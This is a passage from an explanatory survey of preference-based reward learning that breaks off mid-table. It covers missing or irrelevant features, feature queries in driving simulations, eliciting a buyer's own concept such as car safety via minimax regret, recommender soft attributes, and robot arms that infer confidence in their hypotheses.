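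The researchers then hid some of the outcomes that the simulated users cared about, in a version with ten outcomes. The error rose sharply, even though they used the same flexible reward model. A flexible model can combine its inputs in any way, but it has to give two behaviours the same reward if their inputs are the same, as the proof about the coffee robot showed. Flexibility can therefore make up for a missing combination of inputs, but not for a missing input.

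The network will often learn to use its other inputs as stand-ins for the hidden variable, and a 2022 experiment shows how that can go wrong.

### A feeding robot that cannot see the food

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments with neural reward models on several simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm brings its fingertip to a target. In the others, an assistive robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on their arm. A program compared pairs of movements using the true reward function, and a network with two hidden layers learned to predict the program's choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trained the robot for a million steps to maximize the network's reward, and the researchers scored the resulting behaviour with the true reward function.

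In the feeding task, the true reward depends partly on what happens to the food. For one version, the researchers gave the network the spoon's distance from the mouth but withheld the number of food particles.

| Reward used to train the arm | True reward | Successful feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by a network that saw every relevant variable | 126.1 | 97.3% |
| Learned by a network that could not see the food | −120.8 | 4.0% |
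| The true reward, with the food hidden from the arm | 128.9 | 99.0% |

The last row matters most for the objection. An arm trained on the true reward fed the person well without seeing the food, so the task did not require that information. The failure came entirely from the learned reward, which led the arm to bring the spoon close to the person's mouth and spill what was on it.

Tien and colleagues examined which inputs affected the network's reward. The network had put more weight on one of the arm's joint angles and two components of the motor command, all of which they consider irrelevant to the true reward. It had also put more weight on one coordinate of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does matter but cannot show whether any food arrived. The engineer had hoped for stand-ins like these, but they worked well enough only until the arm started to optimise them.

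The researchers also measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one, where 0 means the two are equivalent. On the movements used for training, the distance was 0.17 with everything visible and 0.68 with the food hidden. This differed from the study's tests of noisy answers and larger networks, where the rewards that were further from the truth on the trained arm's movements were slightly closer to it on the training data. A missing input leaves preferences that the network cannot explain even in its training data, so there is at least something to detect, though the researchers could see it here because they had written the true reward themselves.

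The test that hid the food covered only one simulated task, and networks given all the relevant variables also failed. After training on 52,326 comparisons, these networks predicted 93 to 98 per cent of new comparisons correctly, but the arms trained on them succeeded in 60 per cent of feeding attempts, 10 per cent of reaching attempts and about 1 per cent of scratching attempts. In the feeding task, for example, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front in the training movements. The network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction instead of closer to the mouth, so the trained arm moved the food behind the person's head.

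A large network doesn't reliably learn a feature from its parts. Scratching an itch means touching the right spot, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network had the measurements needed to work this out, but it didn't learn the movement even when the researchers gave it more data or made it larger. Performance rose drastically when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened. In one comparison, the larger of two networks was slightly closer to the true reward on the training movements (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the movements that the trained arm made (0.71 against 0.60).

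Asking about the robot's latest behaviour helped learners in the query-policy study, but it did not solve the problem for Tien and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten movements from the newest version of the robot, compared them with one another and with the old ones, and retrained both the network and the robot. The network still predicted comparisons well, but the robot still behaved badly.

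### Too many features or too few

Park and Collins found that leaving out outcomes the simulated users cared about raised the learner's error sharply, while including outcomes they didn't care about raised it modestly. They advise keeping any outcome that has a moderate chance of mattering, but not adding measurements when there is little reason to.

The experiments from 2022 suggest that extra features can do more harm than this. In the reaching task, the robot's performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant inputs. Joint speed was only slightly correlated with reward in the training movements, but the network still learned to reward speed, and the arm folded up and spun. Removing the irrelevant inputs improved the network's predictions only slightly but the robot's behaviour a great deal.

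Park and Collins reported how often the learner mispredicted preferences between new pairs of outcomes, whereas Tien and colleagues had a robot maximise the learned reward. A small wrong weight on an irrelevant feature barely affects predictions, but a robot maximising the reward will push that feature to extremes if it can. The advice to keep plausible features is therefore safer for a learner that chooses among familiar behaviours than for one that can invent new ones.

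The advice also covers only variables that somebody has already thought of. Park and Collins tested their method only on simulated users, for whom they could list ten outcomes and know that the list was complete. Someone fitting an exoskeleton to a patient can decide whether to keep energy use or joint strain on the list, but if the patient cares most about how they look when they walk, someone has to think of that before it can be included.

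## Driving style: asking which feature mattered

When an exoskeleton patient prefers one setting to another, the learner can ask why. This may be the quickest way to learn what the patient cares about, since the reason might save many further comparisons. A question about features is called a feature query. Roboticists borrowed the idea from document sorting, where a program can ask whether a particular word strongly indicates a category, so nobody has to read and label emails one by one.

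Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, suggested that a robot could ask such questions about a skill. After a few demonstrations of pouring water, it might ask whether the height of the bottle matters at the start. If it doesn't, the robot can try starting heights far from those in the demonstrations. Cakmak and Thomaz also noted that some of a robot's variables mean little to most people, such as the rotation of its hand around one axis of an external coordinate frame. They thought the robot might show which variable it means by varying it back and forth while keeping everything else still.

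Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, then looked at the questions people ask when they are the learners. Twelve people watched videos of four simple tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to stand for making a sandwich, and asked roughly 41 questions each. The researchers classed 82 per cent of these as feature queries, for example whether other colours would do. In a second experiment, a humanoid robot asked 18 people three kinds of scripted question, and 13 of them thought its feature queries were the smartest. People took longer to answer these than questions about whether the robot had made a movement correctly (7.2 seconds against 3.3), largely because a few did not understand the feature queries at first. The robot did not learn from the answers, so the experiment shows only how people responded to the questions.

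### Two trajectories and a reason

Basu and colleagues combined feature queries with comparisons. Their learner shows a person two trajectories of a simulated car in the same traffic, asks which one they prefer, and then asks which feature was most responsible. The person chooses from the seven features in the learner's reward function:

- closeness to the middle of the lane
- closeness to the edge of the road
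- alignment with the direction of the road
- distance to other cars
- speed
- being in the right-hand lane
- not driving in reverse

The comparison follows the usual answer model. For the feature, let $|\Delta\Phi_i|$ be the size of the difference between the two trajectories in feature $i$, and let $\gamma$ be a second rationality parameter, which governs how reliably people name the right feature. Then

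$$P(f \mid w, q) = \frac{e^{\gamma\, w_f |\Delta\Phi_f|}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma\, w_i |\Delta\Phi_i|}}.$$

A person is likely to name a feature if it matters to them and the two trajectories differ in it. Someone who hates reversing will not mention it when neither car reverses. However, the formula makes a feature with a large negative weight the least likely to be named. When Basu and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ from real answers, they also take the absolute value of the weight, which fits their description better.

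The learner treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so it multiplies their probabilities. Basu and colleagues chose this to allow for someone who makes a mistake in the comparison but still names the right feature. They mention an alternative in which a feature is a likely answer only if it counts in favour of the chosen trajectory.

Asking which feature mattered helps most when a comparison cannot separate two explanations. Say trajectory A keeps one unit farther from other cars than B does and stays one unit closer to the middle of the lane. The learner's two hypotheses are that distance has a weight of 0.8 and lane position 0.2, or the other way round. A beats B by one unit under both, so hearing that the person prefers A doesn't help the learner tell them apart. If the trajectories match on the other five features and $\gamma$ is 2.5, the value in the simulations,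 a person with the first set of weights names distance 53 per cent of the time and a person with the second set 12 per cent. The answer "distance" is about 4.5 times as likely under the first set, so it raises the learner's probability for that set from 50 to 82 per cent.

### Choosing the question by volume removed

Basu and colleagues pick each question by volume removal. From the learner's belief, an answer $a$ removes

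$$V(q,a) = \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(a \mid w,q)],$$

and the learner asks the question with the highest expected value of $V$, counting each combination of preferred trajectory and named feature as one answer. Averaging over the weights reduces this to

$$1 - \sum_a P(a \mid q)^2,$$

where $P(a \mid q)$ is the learner's own forecast of the answer. A question therefore scores well whenever the learner cannot predict the answer. Two choices of trajectory and seven features make 14 possible answers, and the score reaches its maximum of 13/14 when all 14 look equally likely.

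A pair of identical trajectories also reaches that maximum, because the person can only guess at both parts. So feature queries do not fix the weakness that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal. Basu and colleagues noticed that their rule tended to pick pairs with small differences in very few features, and they thought this made the feature answers more useful. The formula may partly explain this tendency, since small differences make answers hard to predict.

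### Simulated drivers and ten real ones

The simulations used 20 sets of true weights and allowed up to 40 questions, which the learner chose from a pool of about 7,000 built from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 traffic situations. The researchers measured the probability the learner gave to the true weights, the probability it gave to weights close to them, how well its most probable weights aligned with the true ones, and the regret when the car drove in new situations. When the simulated people never made mistakes, adding the feature query improved all four measures.

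It also did so when they made mistakes, but that simulation assumed that people compare more accurately under the richer method. The assumption was based on the pilot study, where rationality rose from 1.6 to 5.65. The pilot users also agreed that the feature queries helped them compare, rating this 6.0 out of 7 on average. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the assumed difference in accuracy. The test with perfect answers did not rely on that difference, so it is better evidence that the reasons themselves help.

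Basu and colleagues also varied how reliably the simulated people named features, while the learner kept assuming the same reliability. As the answers became less reliable, the learner's performance fell towards that of a learner using comparisons alone. Careless answers to a feature query therefore seem to do little harm, as long as the mistakes are random.

In the user study, ten students with at least a year's driving experience each answered 20 questions of each type. They then saw the best trajectory under each of the two learned reward functions for ten new situations. They chose the one from the richer questions 74 per cent of the time, and also rated it higher for matching what they wanted. Ten students is a small sample, and 20 rich questions take more effort to answer than 20 plain ones, though the participants didn't seem to mind. Naming one of seven features can add up to 2.8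 bits to the one bit from a comparison.

### The trouble with "I don't know"

People cannot always say why they prefer something, so Basu and colleagues tested letting them skip the feature query. If someone skips, the learner uses only their comparison. A simulated person skips when all seven features are about equally likely answers, each with a probability between about 0.08 and 0.21. The results below are for one set of true weights after 40 questions, averaged over 100 runs.

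| | Probability of the true weights | Probability of weights close to them |
|---|---|---|
| No skipping | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Skipping allowed | 0.016 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Skipping allowed, and the learner expects it | 0.003 | 0.23 |

Allowing people to skip helped, since it spared the learner some near-random answers. But when the learner was also told when to expect a skip, it did about as badly as if it had never asked for features. This surprised Basu and colleagues, because the learner should have been able to waste fewer questions. They suspect that volume removal works poorly with this model of the user. One possible cause is that a skipped question can score at most 0.5, while a question that gets both answers can score up to 0.93. The learner would then avoid any question that some plausible weights would lead a person to skip, even if the comparison in it would teach a lot.

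The model also treats every skip as a sign that the listed features matter about equally. Someone whose real reason isn't on the list might well answer "I don't know" too, but the learner would discard that answer and keep the comparison.

### A reason from the robot's own list

Suppose a passenger gets carsick and wants the car to brake gently. None of the seven features measures braking. Trajectory A again keeps farther from other cars and closer to the middle of the lane. It also brakes early and softly, while B brakes late and hard. The passenger prefers A, and the learner asks which of the seven features was responsible. The passenger says distance to other cars, which seems closest because a car that brakes early leaves a bigger gap.

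One answer moves the learner from even odds to 82 per cent for the hypothesis that distance matters most, and three such answers move it to 99 per cent. The comparisons alone would have left it at even odds, so the feature query caused the error here. The car will now leave bigger gaps but may still brake just as hard.

The careless answers in the simulation were random, so they pushed the learner in different directions and partly cancelled out, but a passenger who always picks the same stand-in feature pushes it the same way each time. A feature query gives the learner more evidence about weights, but it cannot reveal a missing feature, because the answer is always one of the learner's own features. The user study could not have exposed the problem either, because both learners had the same seven features, so participants were choosing between two cars that ignored the same things.

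### Adding "none of these"

One participant in the experiment with the twelve learners asked, "Is color the only criterion or are there other requirements?" A robot could leave room for the same possibility by adding "none of these" to its list of answers. The answer model then needs a term for whatever the list leaves out. Let $m$ be the amount by which A beats B in those unlisted respects, negative if B is better. The probability that the person says "none of these" becomes

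$$P(\text{none} \mid w, m, q) = \frac{e^{\gamma |m|}}{e^{\gamma |m|} + \sum_i e^{\gamma\, w_i |\Delta\Phi_i|}},$$

and the same sum goes under the line for each listed feature. The comparison has to change too, because the unlisted part influenced it:

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w, m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R_w(A) - R_w(B) + m]}}.$$

For the carsick passenger, "none of these" is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the learner stays at even odds instead of learning something false.

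The change to the comparison matters more in the coffee example. There, the person picked the slow route D over the fast route A because D kept the coffee away from them, and the learner became 99.75 per cent sure that they mainly cared about the laptop. If the person adds "none of these", and the learner takes this to mean that the unlisted part favoured either A or D by one unit, the learner's belief that the laptop matters most rises only from 50 to 50.9 per cent.

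Without the "none of these" option, the person's choices of A over B and then D over A cancelled out, and the robot's average regret was 1.292. When "none of these" is attached to the second answer, the learner hardly counts that answer. It ends up 99.7 per cent sure, correctly, that speed matters most, and the robot takes A. The regret falls to 0.992, all of it because the robot never takes C, the fast route that keeps the coffee away from the person. Adding "none of these" does not help the robot choose C.

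The learner would know that something is missing, but not what it is or how to measure it. Two people who both say "none of these" may mean different things, and one person may mean different things on two occasions. The answer might not refer to a feature at all. Peng and colleagues, whose method comes next, give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball and does not care about the bounciness, colour or size of balls as such. The learner also has to decide what to assume about $m$, which can change with every question. If it assumes $m$ is large, it will ignore comparisons that would have taught it about the weights. If it assumes $m$ is small, it will keep drawing the wrong conclusions from the person's choices.

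The learner also wouldn't seek out the pairs most likely to elicit "none of these". When two trajectories match on every listed feature, the new answer has the same probability under all weights, so the earlier proof still applies and the question has no information gain about the weights. The person can therefore give that answer only if the learner happens to show them a suitable pair.

People may not use the option even when it fits, since picking something from the list is easier. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar reluctance in language models. On selection problems with no valid option, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" 61 per cent of the time and Claude-4.5-S only 3 per cent. None of the four models tested chose it when a valid option existed. A designer who tested the extension on users simulated by models like these would probably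 see the new answer too rarely.

A learner might instead try to build the missing feature from people's answers. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) did this with a neural network that added one learned feature to the hand-coded ones. But the method chose its questions using only the hand-coded features and trained the network afterwards, so it could not choose questions to learn about the new feature.

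### What people leave unmentioned

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, get more training data from each reason a person gives. They ask which of two options the person prefers and which is better on each feature, and have the person describe in words which features mattered. They assume that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant to that choice. Swapping the two options' values for an irrelevant feature wouldn't change the choice, so the program adds the swapped pairs to its data with the same answer. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single comparison yields up to 31 additional pairs.

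The method learned faster than plain comparisons in a simulated task about choosing mushrooms by six features, such as colour and smell. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task that used descriptions from real people. The language model GPT-4 translated these descriptions into a list of relevant and irrelevant features. In a study with 36 people, those who described the important features did not find this harder or more frustrating than plain comparisons. Those who only answered a question about every feature found it harder and took longer.

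None of these tests allowed for a reason outside the list of features. In the mushroom study, the researchers gave participants a reward function over the six features and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it, instead of having them use their own tastes. GPT-4 had to express every description of a flight using eight features, which covered four airlines, price, arrival time and stops.

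Suppose a traveller chooses a flight because it has more legroom, and the translation correctly marks all eight features as irrelevant. The program then swaps the features between the two flights in every combination but keeps the answer. One combination swaps the flights completely, so the data now also contain the opposite preference. All the pairs cancel like this, and the program learns nothing from the answer. That is a fairly good outcome, much like handling "none of these" properly. But if the traveller mentions both legroom and price, the translation keeps only price, and the program attributes the whole choice to it. Because the program also treats the other seven features as irrelevant, it can become more confident in the wrong explanation than a learner given only the choice. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that matching people's words to the right features is hard in practice.

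Fixed lists are still common. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), users compare two states and say which one better respects a named feature. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses a language model to infer, from a set of options, which feature lay behind a person's choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) accepts reasons as free-form sentences, but in its tests a program supplied the reasons, so none could fall outside what the simulator measured.

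Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, come closest to doing without a preset list of features. Their annotators watch two videos of a robot, name whatever aspects they think matter, and say which video is better on each. For a robot moving toast to a plate, 295 pairs of videos produced 1,477 such judgements under 41 labels. One aspect was hygiene, since the robot sometimes picked up the toast with its gripper instead of the spatula. A designer could easily have left that out. A single network takes a video and a label and returns a score, so a new label does not need a new term in the reward function.

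Robots trained this way outperformed the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points across four real tasks. The comparison methods used imitation, success signals, a single overall preference, or the new method's own scores averaged into one number. None had people judge a fixed list of aspects, so the experiments do not separate the benefit of letting people name aspects from the benefit of judging several aspects one at a time.

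Some features would still be missing. The network scores what two cameras record, so an annotator could write "quiet", but the network would not receive the sound of a plate clattering. Torne and colleagues also have to fix the set of labels before they train the robot's behaviour, by picking representative ones by hand or merging synonyms automatically, and they name this as a limitation. The labels also depended on what the videos showed. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, the annotator at first commented on whether each fold happened, and mentioned wrinkles and alignment only once the folds were reliable. An annotator would probably not name a feature on which no two videos differ, and the method has no rule for choosing pairs that would reveal it.

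## Product choice: asking a user to define a feature

The annotators in the toast experiment could name a new aspect of the task, but the method had no way to choose videos that would show what the name meant. Researchers on product recommendation had studied a similar problem years earlier. A car buyer may care a great deal about safety, but no column in the catalogue measures it. In *Preference Elicitation with Subjective Features*, Boutilier (2009) imagines three buyers. One wants airbags, a good crash rating for the rear seats and a certain kind of child restraint. Another looks at the brakes and tyres and wants the fuel to shut off automatically. The third wants airbags, stability control and a particular class of tyre. Adding a safety column would not help, because each buyer defines safety differently.

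Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2009), in *Online Feature Elicitation in Interactive Optimization*, designed a system that lets car buyers use their own word for a feature and asks them what the word covers. It tries to learn only as much of the definition as it needs to recommend a good car.

### A bonus for products that fit

The catalogue describes each product $x$ by attributes, such as whether a car has side airbags. The buyer's own feature is a concept $c$, a rule that gives a product 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers mostly work with rules that list attributes a product must have or must lack. The utility of a product is then

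$$U_{w,c}(x) = R_w(x) + w_c\,c(x),$$

where $R_w(x)$ is the usual weighted sum over catalogue attributes and $w_c$ is a bonus for products that fit the concept.

The system keeps the set $W$ of weights that its answers so far allow, and a second set, $V$, of definitions that they allow. If the buyer calls a car safe, every definition that the car fails drops out of $V$. If the buyer calls it unsafe, every definition that it meets drops out. The worst-case regret of recommending $x$ now covers both sets:

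$$MR(x; W, V) = \max_{w \in W}\,\max_{c \in V}\,\max_{x'}\,[U_{w,c}(x') - U_{w,c}(x)].$$

The system recommends the product for which this number is smallest. An imaginary adversary chooses the weights, the definition and a rival product to make the recommendation look as bad as possible. The adversary would like a definition that gives the bonus to the rival but not to the recommended product.

With 30 attributes, each of which the buyer may require, forbid or ignore, there are about 200 trillion possible definitions, too many to check one by one. The program starts with one pair, a set of weights and a definition, and finds the product that does best against it. It then searches for the pair that is worst for this product, adds that pair to its list and solves the problem again. It stops when no new pair is worse for the product than those already on the list.

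### Four cars and seven definitions

An invented example shows why the system can leave most of a definition unlearned. A buyer calls a car safe if it has a particular set of features, which may be any one, two or all three of side airbags, stability control and a top crash rating. That makes seven possible definitions. The system already has the buyer's other preferences and the value they place on safety, which is 8.

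| Car | Catalogue reward | Safety equipment | Utility if the definition omits the crash rating | Utility if it includes the crash rating | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupé | 20 | none | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| Saloon | 18 | airbags, stability control | 26 | 18 | 5 |
| Estate | 15 | all three | 23 | 23 | 3 |
| Van | 10 | crash rating | 10 | 10 or 18 | 16 |

The estate has the smallest worst-case regret. Recommending it would be a mistake only if the saloon also counts as safe, so the system asks the buyer whether it does. If the buyer says yes, the saloon is the best car under all three remaining definitions. If the buyer says no, the estate is the best car under all four that remain. Either way, the regret is zero after one question, whereas telling all seven definitions apart takes at least three yes-or-no questions.

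After a "no", the system could still learn something by asking about the van, which counts as safe only if the crash rating is the sole requirement. If the four remaining definitions are equally likely, the answer would provide an average of 0.81 bits of information. But the buyer should get the estate whatever they say about the van, so the system stops asking.

Sometimes the system doesn't need to ask anything. If safety were worth 2 or less, the coupé would be at least as good as any other car under all seven definitions. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in general, the regret is zero if every product that might fit the concept has a catalogue reward below the highest one by at least the bonus.

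### Choosing between two kinds of question

In a real shop, the system would not know the buyer's weights either. In 2010, Boutilier and colleagues dropped the assumption that it does. They added comparison queries to membership queries, which ask whether a product fits the concept ("do you consider this car safe?").

Comparisons become harder to interpret, because safety may have been the reason for the answer. If the buyer prefers $x$ to $y$, all the system learns is that

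$$R_w(x) + w_c\,c(x) > R_w(y) + w_c\,c(y).$$

If both cars are safe, the bonus cancels out. If only $x$ is safe, the answer may only reflect a large bonus. The program therefore keeps a separate condition for each of the four cases, which ties the weights to the definitions. The researchers also tried asking, with every comparison, whether each car was safe. This makes the answer easy to interpret but triples the number of questions.

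To decide which kind of question to ask, the system looks at the product it would recommend now, $x^*$, and at the adversary's rival, $x^a$. Under the adversary's weights and definition, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{R_w(x^a) - R_w(x^*)}_{\text{reward regret}} \;+\; \underbrace{w_c\,[c(x^a) - c(x^*)]}_{\text{concept regret}}.$$

If concept regret is larger and the buyer's answers leave open whether at least one of the two products fits, the system asks a membership query. Otherwise it asks the buyer to compare the two products.

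The membership query is about one of the same two products. If the adversary's definition includes only the rival, the system asks about its own recommendation, since a "yes" would remove the rival's advantage. If the definition includes both products, the system asks about the rival, as it did with the saloon. If the definition includes neither, the system asks about the rival as long as some open definition includes it.

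Suppose, in the example, that the system is told only that safety is worth between 1 and 8. The estate is still the most cautious choice, but it could now be worse than the coupé by 4 if safety is worth just 1. The reward regret is 5 and the concept regret −1, so the system asks the buyer to compare the estate with the coupé. If the buyer prefers the coupé, they value safety at less than 5. The saloon is then the most cautious choice, and the system next asks them to compare it with the coupé. If they pick the saloon, it is safe by their definition and is the best car for them. If they pick the coupé, either the saloon is not safe by their definition or they value safety at less than 2. Their answers don't show which is true, but the coupé is the best car in both cases.

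A buyer who had preferred the estate to the coupé would be asked to compare the estate with the saloon, which also identifies the buyer's definition. Two questions are enough in either case, and neither is directly about the definition.

### Simulated buyers

In the 2009 experiments, the system knew the buyer's weights and asked only membership queries. Products had 30 yes-or-no attributes, with random constraints on which combinations existed, and definitions had five requirements on average. The rival strategy, halving, comes from research on learning concepts exactly. It asks about random products until the buyer says yes to one, then changes that product's attributes one at a time to see which matter.

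Asking about the current recommendation or its rival worked much better than halving. When the bonus was 5 per cent of the highest possible reward, this rule cut worst-case regret by 80 per cent in about five questions, while halving needed nearly 30. A more valuable feature needs a more exact definition, so with a bonus of 50 per cent the rule needed about 25 questions and halving more than 60.

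Halving uses most of its questions to search for one product that fits. In one setting, it still had a regret of 5 after 100 questions. When the buyer could name one safe car at the start, the initial regret fell from over 35 to 15, and halving then reached zero regret in ten questions. This suggests that a program should begin by asking for such an example, as a shop assistant probably would.

In the 2010 experiments, both the weights and the definition were uncertain. The smaller problems had 20 attributes, and about 2,100 of the million possible combinations existed as products. Definitions drew on five attributes, so there were 243 possible definitions. The system knew each attribute's weight only to within half its range, and its best initial recommendation could lose about 60 per cent of the utility of the adversary's choice. Switching between the two kinds of question halved the worst-case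 regret in about 12 questions. Favouring membership queries until the definition no longer mattered did almost as well, and the difference was not significant.

The researchers also tried a rule that chooses the single question with the largest guaranteed drop in regret. It took about 60 seconds to choose a question, compared with half a second for the switching rule. Its results were slightly worse, presumably because the best single question is not always the best one to start a series with.

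With ten attributes, there were 59,049 possible definitions, and 100 questions cut the worst-case regret to about a sixth of its initial value. No car buyer would answer that many questions, but the simulated buyer's actual loss was much smaller than the worst case. On the smaller problems, that loss fell to roughly 2 per cent of the initial regret after ten questions, and the system recommended the best product after about 30 on average. As in Regan and Boutilier's experiments, many of the later questions only prove that a recommendation is good, so a shop that did not need the proof could stop much earlier.

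All the buyers were simulated, and each had a definition of exactly the form the system assumes. The method also does not allow for mistakes, so one careless answer about whether a car is safe can permanently remove the true definition from $V$.

### What the buyer has to supply

In the coffee example, the learner assigned no value to the most useful question because none of its hypotheses included clearance from the person. Boutilier and colleagues avoid this problem by adding an undefined term to the utility model. Once the buyer says that safety matters, the hypotheses differ on which cars are safe, so questions about safety can change the recommendation. The system chooses among these questions using the same regret measure it uses for questions about weights.

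This depends on the buyer mentioning the feature. If they don't, the model has no term $c$, and the system will ask about engine size and price until its regret is zero.

The definition must also use catalogue attributes. Two cars with identical catalogue entries satisfy the same definitions, so the earlier proof about behaviours that match on every feature applies to them. If one car has a sticky seat-belt buckle that the catalogue doesn't record, the buyer can't teach the system that the car is unsafe. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that, because definitions use only catalogue attributes, one could in principle learn everything from preferences over those attributes. The buyer's word saves many questions and lets the rest of the utility model stay simple, but like Park and Collins's Gaussian process, it can only combine inputs the system already has.

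### Words that the catalogue cannot define

In his 2009 slides, Boutilier points out that some judgements, such as whether a car looks cute or sporty, have no definition in terms of the catalogue. He suggests predicting them from other people's ratings and labels.

In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) develop this idea for films. They start with a recommender trained only on ratings, which represents each film as a point in a 50-dimensional space. They then collect films that users tagged as "funny" and films that the same users tagged with other words, and fit the direction in the space that best separates the two groups. The system rates a film as funnier the further it lies in that direction, without anyone having to define "funny".

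People also use the same word differently. "Funny" can mean slapstick to one person and dry political satire to another. The method therefore splits users into groups, then repeatedly fits a direction for each group and moves each user to the group whose direction best explains their tags. To test it, the researchers merged the tags "family", "friendship" and "love story" into a single tag, "relationship", with each user keeping only one of the three meanings. A single direction put 63 per cent of film pairs in the right order, compared with 84 per cent when each group had its own direction.

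The ratings limit which features a user can define here, as the catalogue did for cars. When the researchers added a tag for films released in odd-numbered years, a single direction did barely better than chance, because nothing in the ratings had trained the recommender to represent whether a year was odd or even. Göpfert and colleagues treat such a failure as a sign that an attribute is of little use for expressing preferences. That seems fair for odd years, but a viewer with epilepsy may need to avoid flashing lights, and because few other viewers care about them, the ratings may contain no trace of this attribute. The researchers also excluded rare words before training. The film data had 30,745 different tags, and they trained directions for only 164 of the most widely used.

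*Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used these directions to choose questions. Its system shows five films, asks which one the user likes best, and then asks, for example, whether they would prefer something more or less thought-provoking. In a simulated environment, choosing questions by expected improvement worked best, ahead of two information-based scores. On film data with 16 simulated users, asking both kinds of question improved recommendations by 10 to 20 per cent over asking about films alone, on a standard measure of ranking quality. Allowing for uncertainty about what a word means helped by up to a similar amount.

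Questions about words alone did worst on the film data. Biyik and colleagues think this may be because some important qualities of films have no tag, and a user can still express a taste for those by choosing a film. They did not test their system with real users. They also assumed that everyone means the same thing by a word, so their system doesn't use the personal meanings that Göpfert and colleagues had learned to separate.

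### Buyers who have not named the feature

People often discover what they want only when they see it or notice it is missing. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2016) lets users add features as they go. The system proposes an option, such as a trip, and the user changes it into one they like a little better. The system records the pair and checks whether any set of weights ranks every improved option above the one it replaced. If none does, it asks why the latest change was an improvement. The answer becomes a new feature with a starting weight of zero, which later corrections adjust.

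They prove a limit on the average regret over $T$ rounds:

$$\text{average regret} \le \frac{2F\,\lVert w^* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\xi_t + \eta_t).$$

Here $F$ bounds the size of the feature vectors, $w^*$ is the vector of the user's true weights, and $\alpha$ is the share of the possible improvement that the user's changes achieve. $\xi_t$ accounts for the user's mistakes, and $\eta_t$ is the part of the improvement in round $t$ that comes from features the system doesn't have yet. More rounds shrink the first part of the limit, but if the same missing feature keeps driving the user's corrections, the average of $\eta_t$ shrinks only when the system acquires that feature.

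In an artificial task with 50 features and 20 simulated users, the system started with two features and reached a median loss of zero after 41 rounds, when it had acquired about 30. A learner that had all 50 features from the start took 11 rounds, while learners with a fixed 80 per cent of the features never reached a median loss of zero. On a trip-planning task built from data on ten cities, the system matched a learner that had 60 per cent of the features from about round 50, though it had acquired only about 20 features compared with the other learner's 75.

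The check for consistent weights can fail to detect a missing feature. Suppose the coffee robot's weights on speed and laptop clearance can take any value, and the person changes every proposal to route C, which is almost as fast as A and keeps clear of the person. If the robot proposes A and then B, weights of −1 on speed and −2 on laptop clearance rank C above both, so the check passes and the robot never asks why. Each time the person replaces A with C, the weight on speed falls by only 0.01, so the robot goes on to propose A about a hundred times. It then settles on C, having learned weights that imply the person dislikes both speed and a dry laptop. Forbidding negative weights would have exposed the problem at the first correction. The check can also raise a false alarm when the feature list is complete, because a careless user's corrections may not fit any weights. The system may then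 ask for a reason every round, though Teso and colleagues did not see this in their tests.

The system also requires the user's reason as a fully defined feature. Teso and colleagues assume an interface that translates a remark such as "I prefer indoor activities during winter" into a formula, and their simulated users pick from the complete list of true features. If a user answered "because it's safer", the system would still need to learn what "safer" means to that user, which Boutilier and colleagues' system does by asking about particular cars. Unlike Boutilier and colleagues' system, this one asks for a reason whenever its weights stop fitting the user's feedback, even if the missing feature would not change which trip is best for the user.

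## A robot arm that notices when no hypothesis fits

The check that Teso and colleagues run on a user's changes can only pass or fail, so one careless change can set it off even when the list of features is complete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, gave robot arms a graded measure. The robot estimates how well its hypotheses explain a person's push on the arm, and it learns little from a push that they explain badly. Two years later, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* called this estimate situational confidence and extended the method to demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through a whole movement.

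### Confidence as a second unknown

Learners usually fix the rationality parameter $\beta$ in advance. Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it along with the weights. For each weight vector $w$, the learner works out how large $\beta$ would have to be for a person with those weights to behave as this person did. If the behaviour is nearly the best possible under $w$, a large $\beta$ fits. If it looks random, a $\beta$ near zero fits. The learner keeps a joint belief over both unknowns and updates it after each demonstration $\xi$:

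$$b'(w,\beta) \propto b(w,\beta)\,P(\xi \mid w,\beta), \qquad P(\xi \mid w,\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta R_w(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'} e^{\beta R_w(\xi')}}.$$

The sum runs over all the movements the person could have made.

Suppose the coffee robot can take only routes A and B and a new route F, a slow detour that keeps well clear of the person. F scores 0.2 for speed and 0.4 for laptop clearance. The true reward of F is 1.24, compared with 0.8 for A, so the person guides the arm along F. The learner considers the same two weights on speed as before and three values of $\beta$, all equally likely at the start.

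| Route shown | $\beta$ | Probability if $w=0.8$ | Probability if $w=0.2$ |
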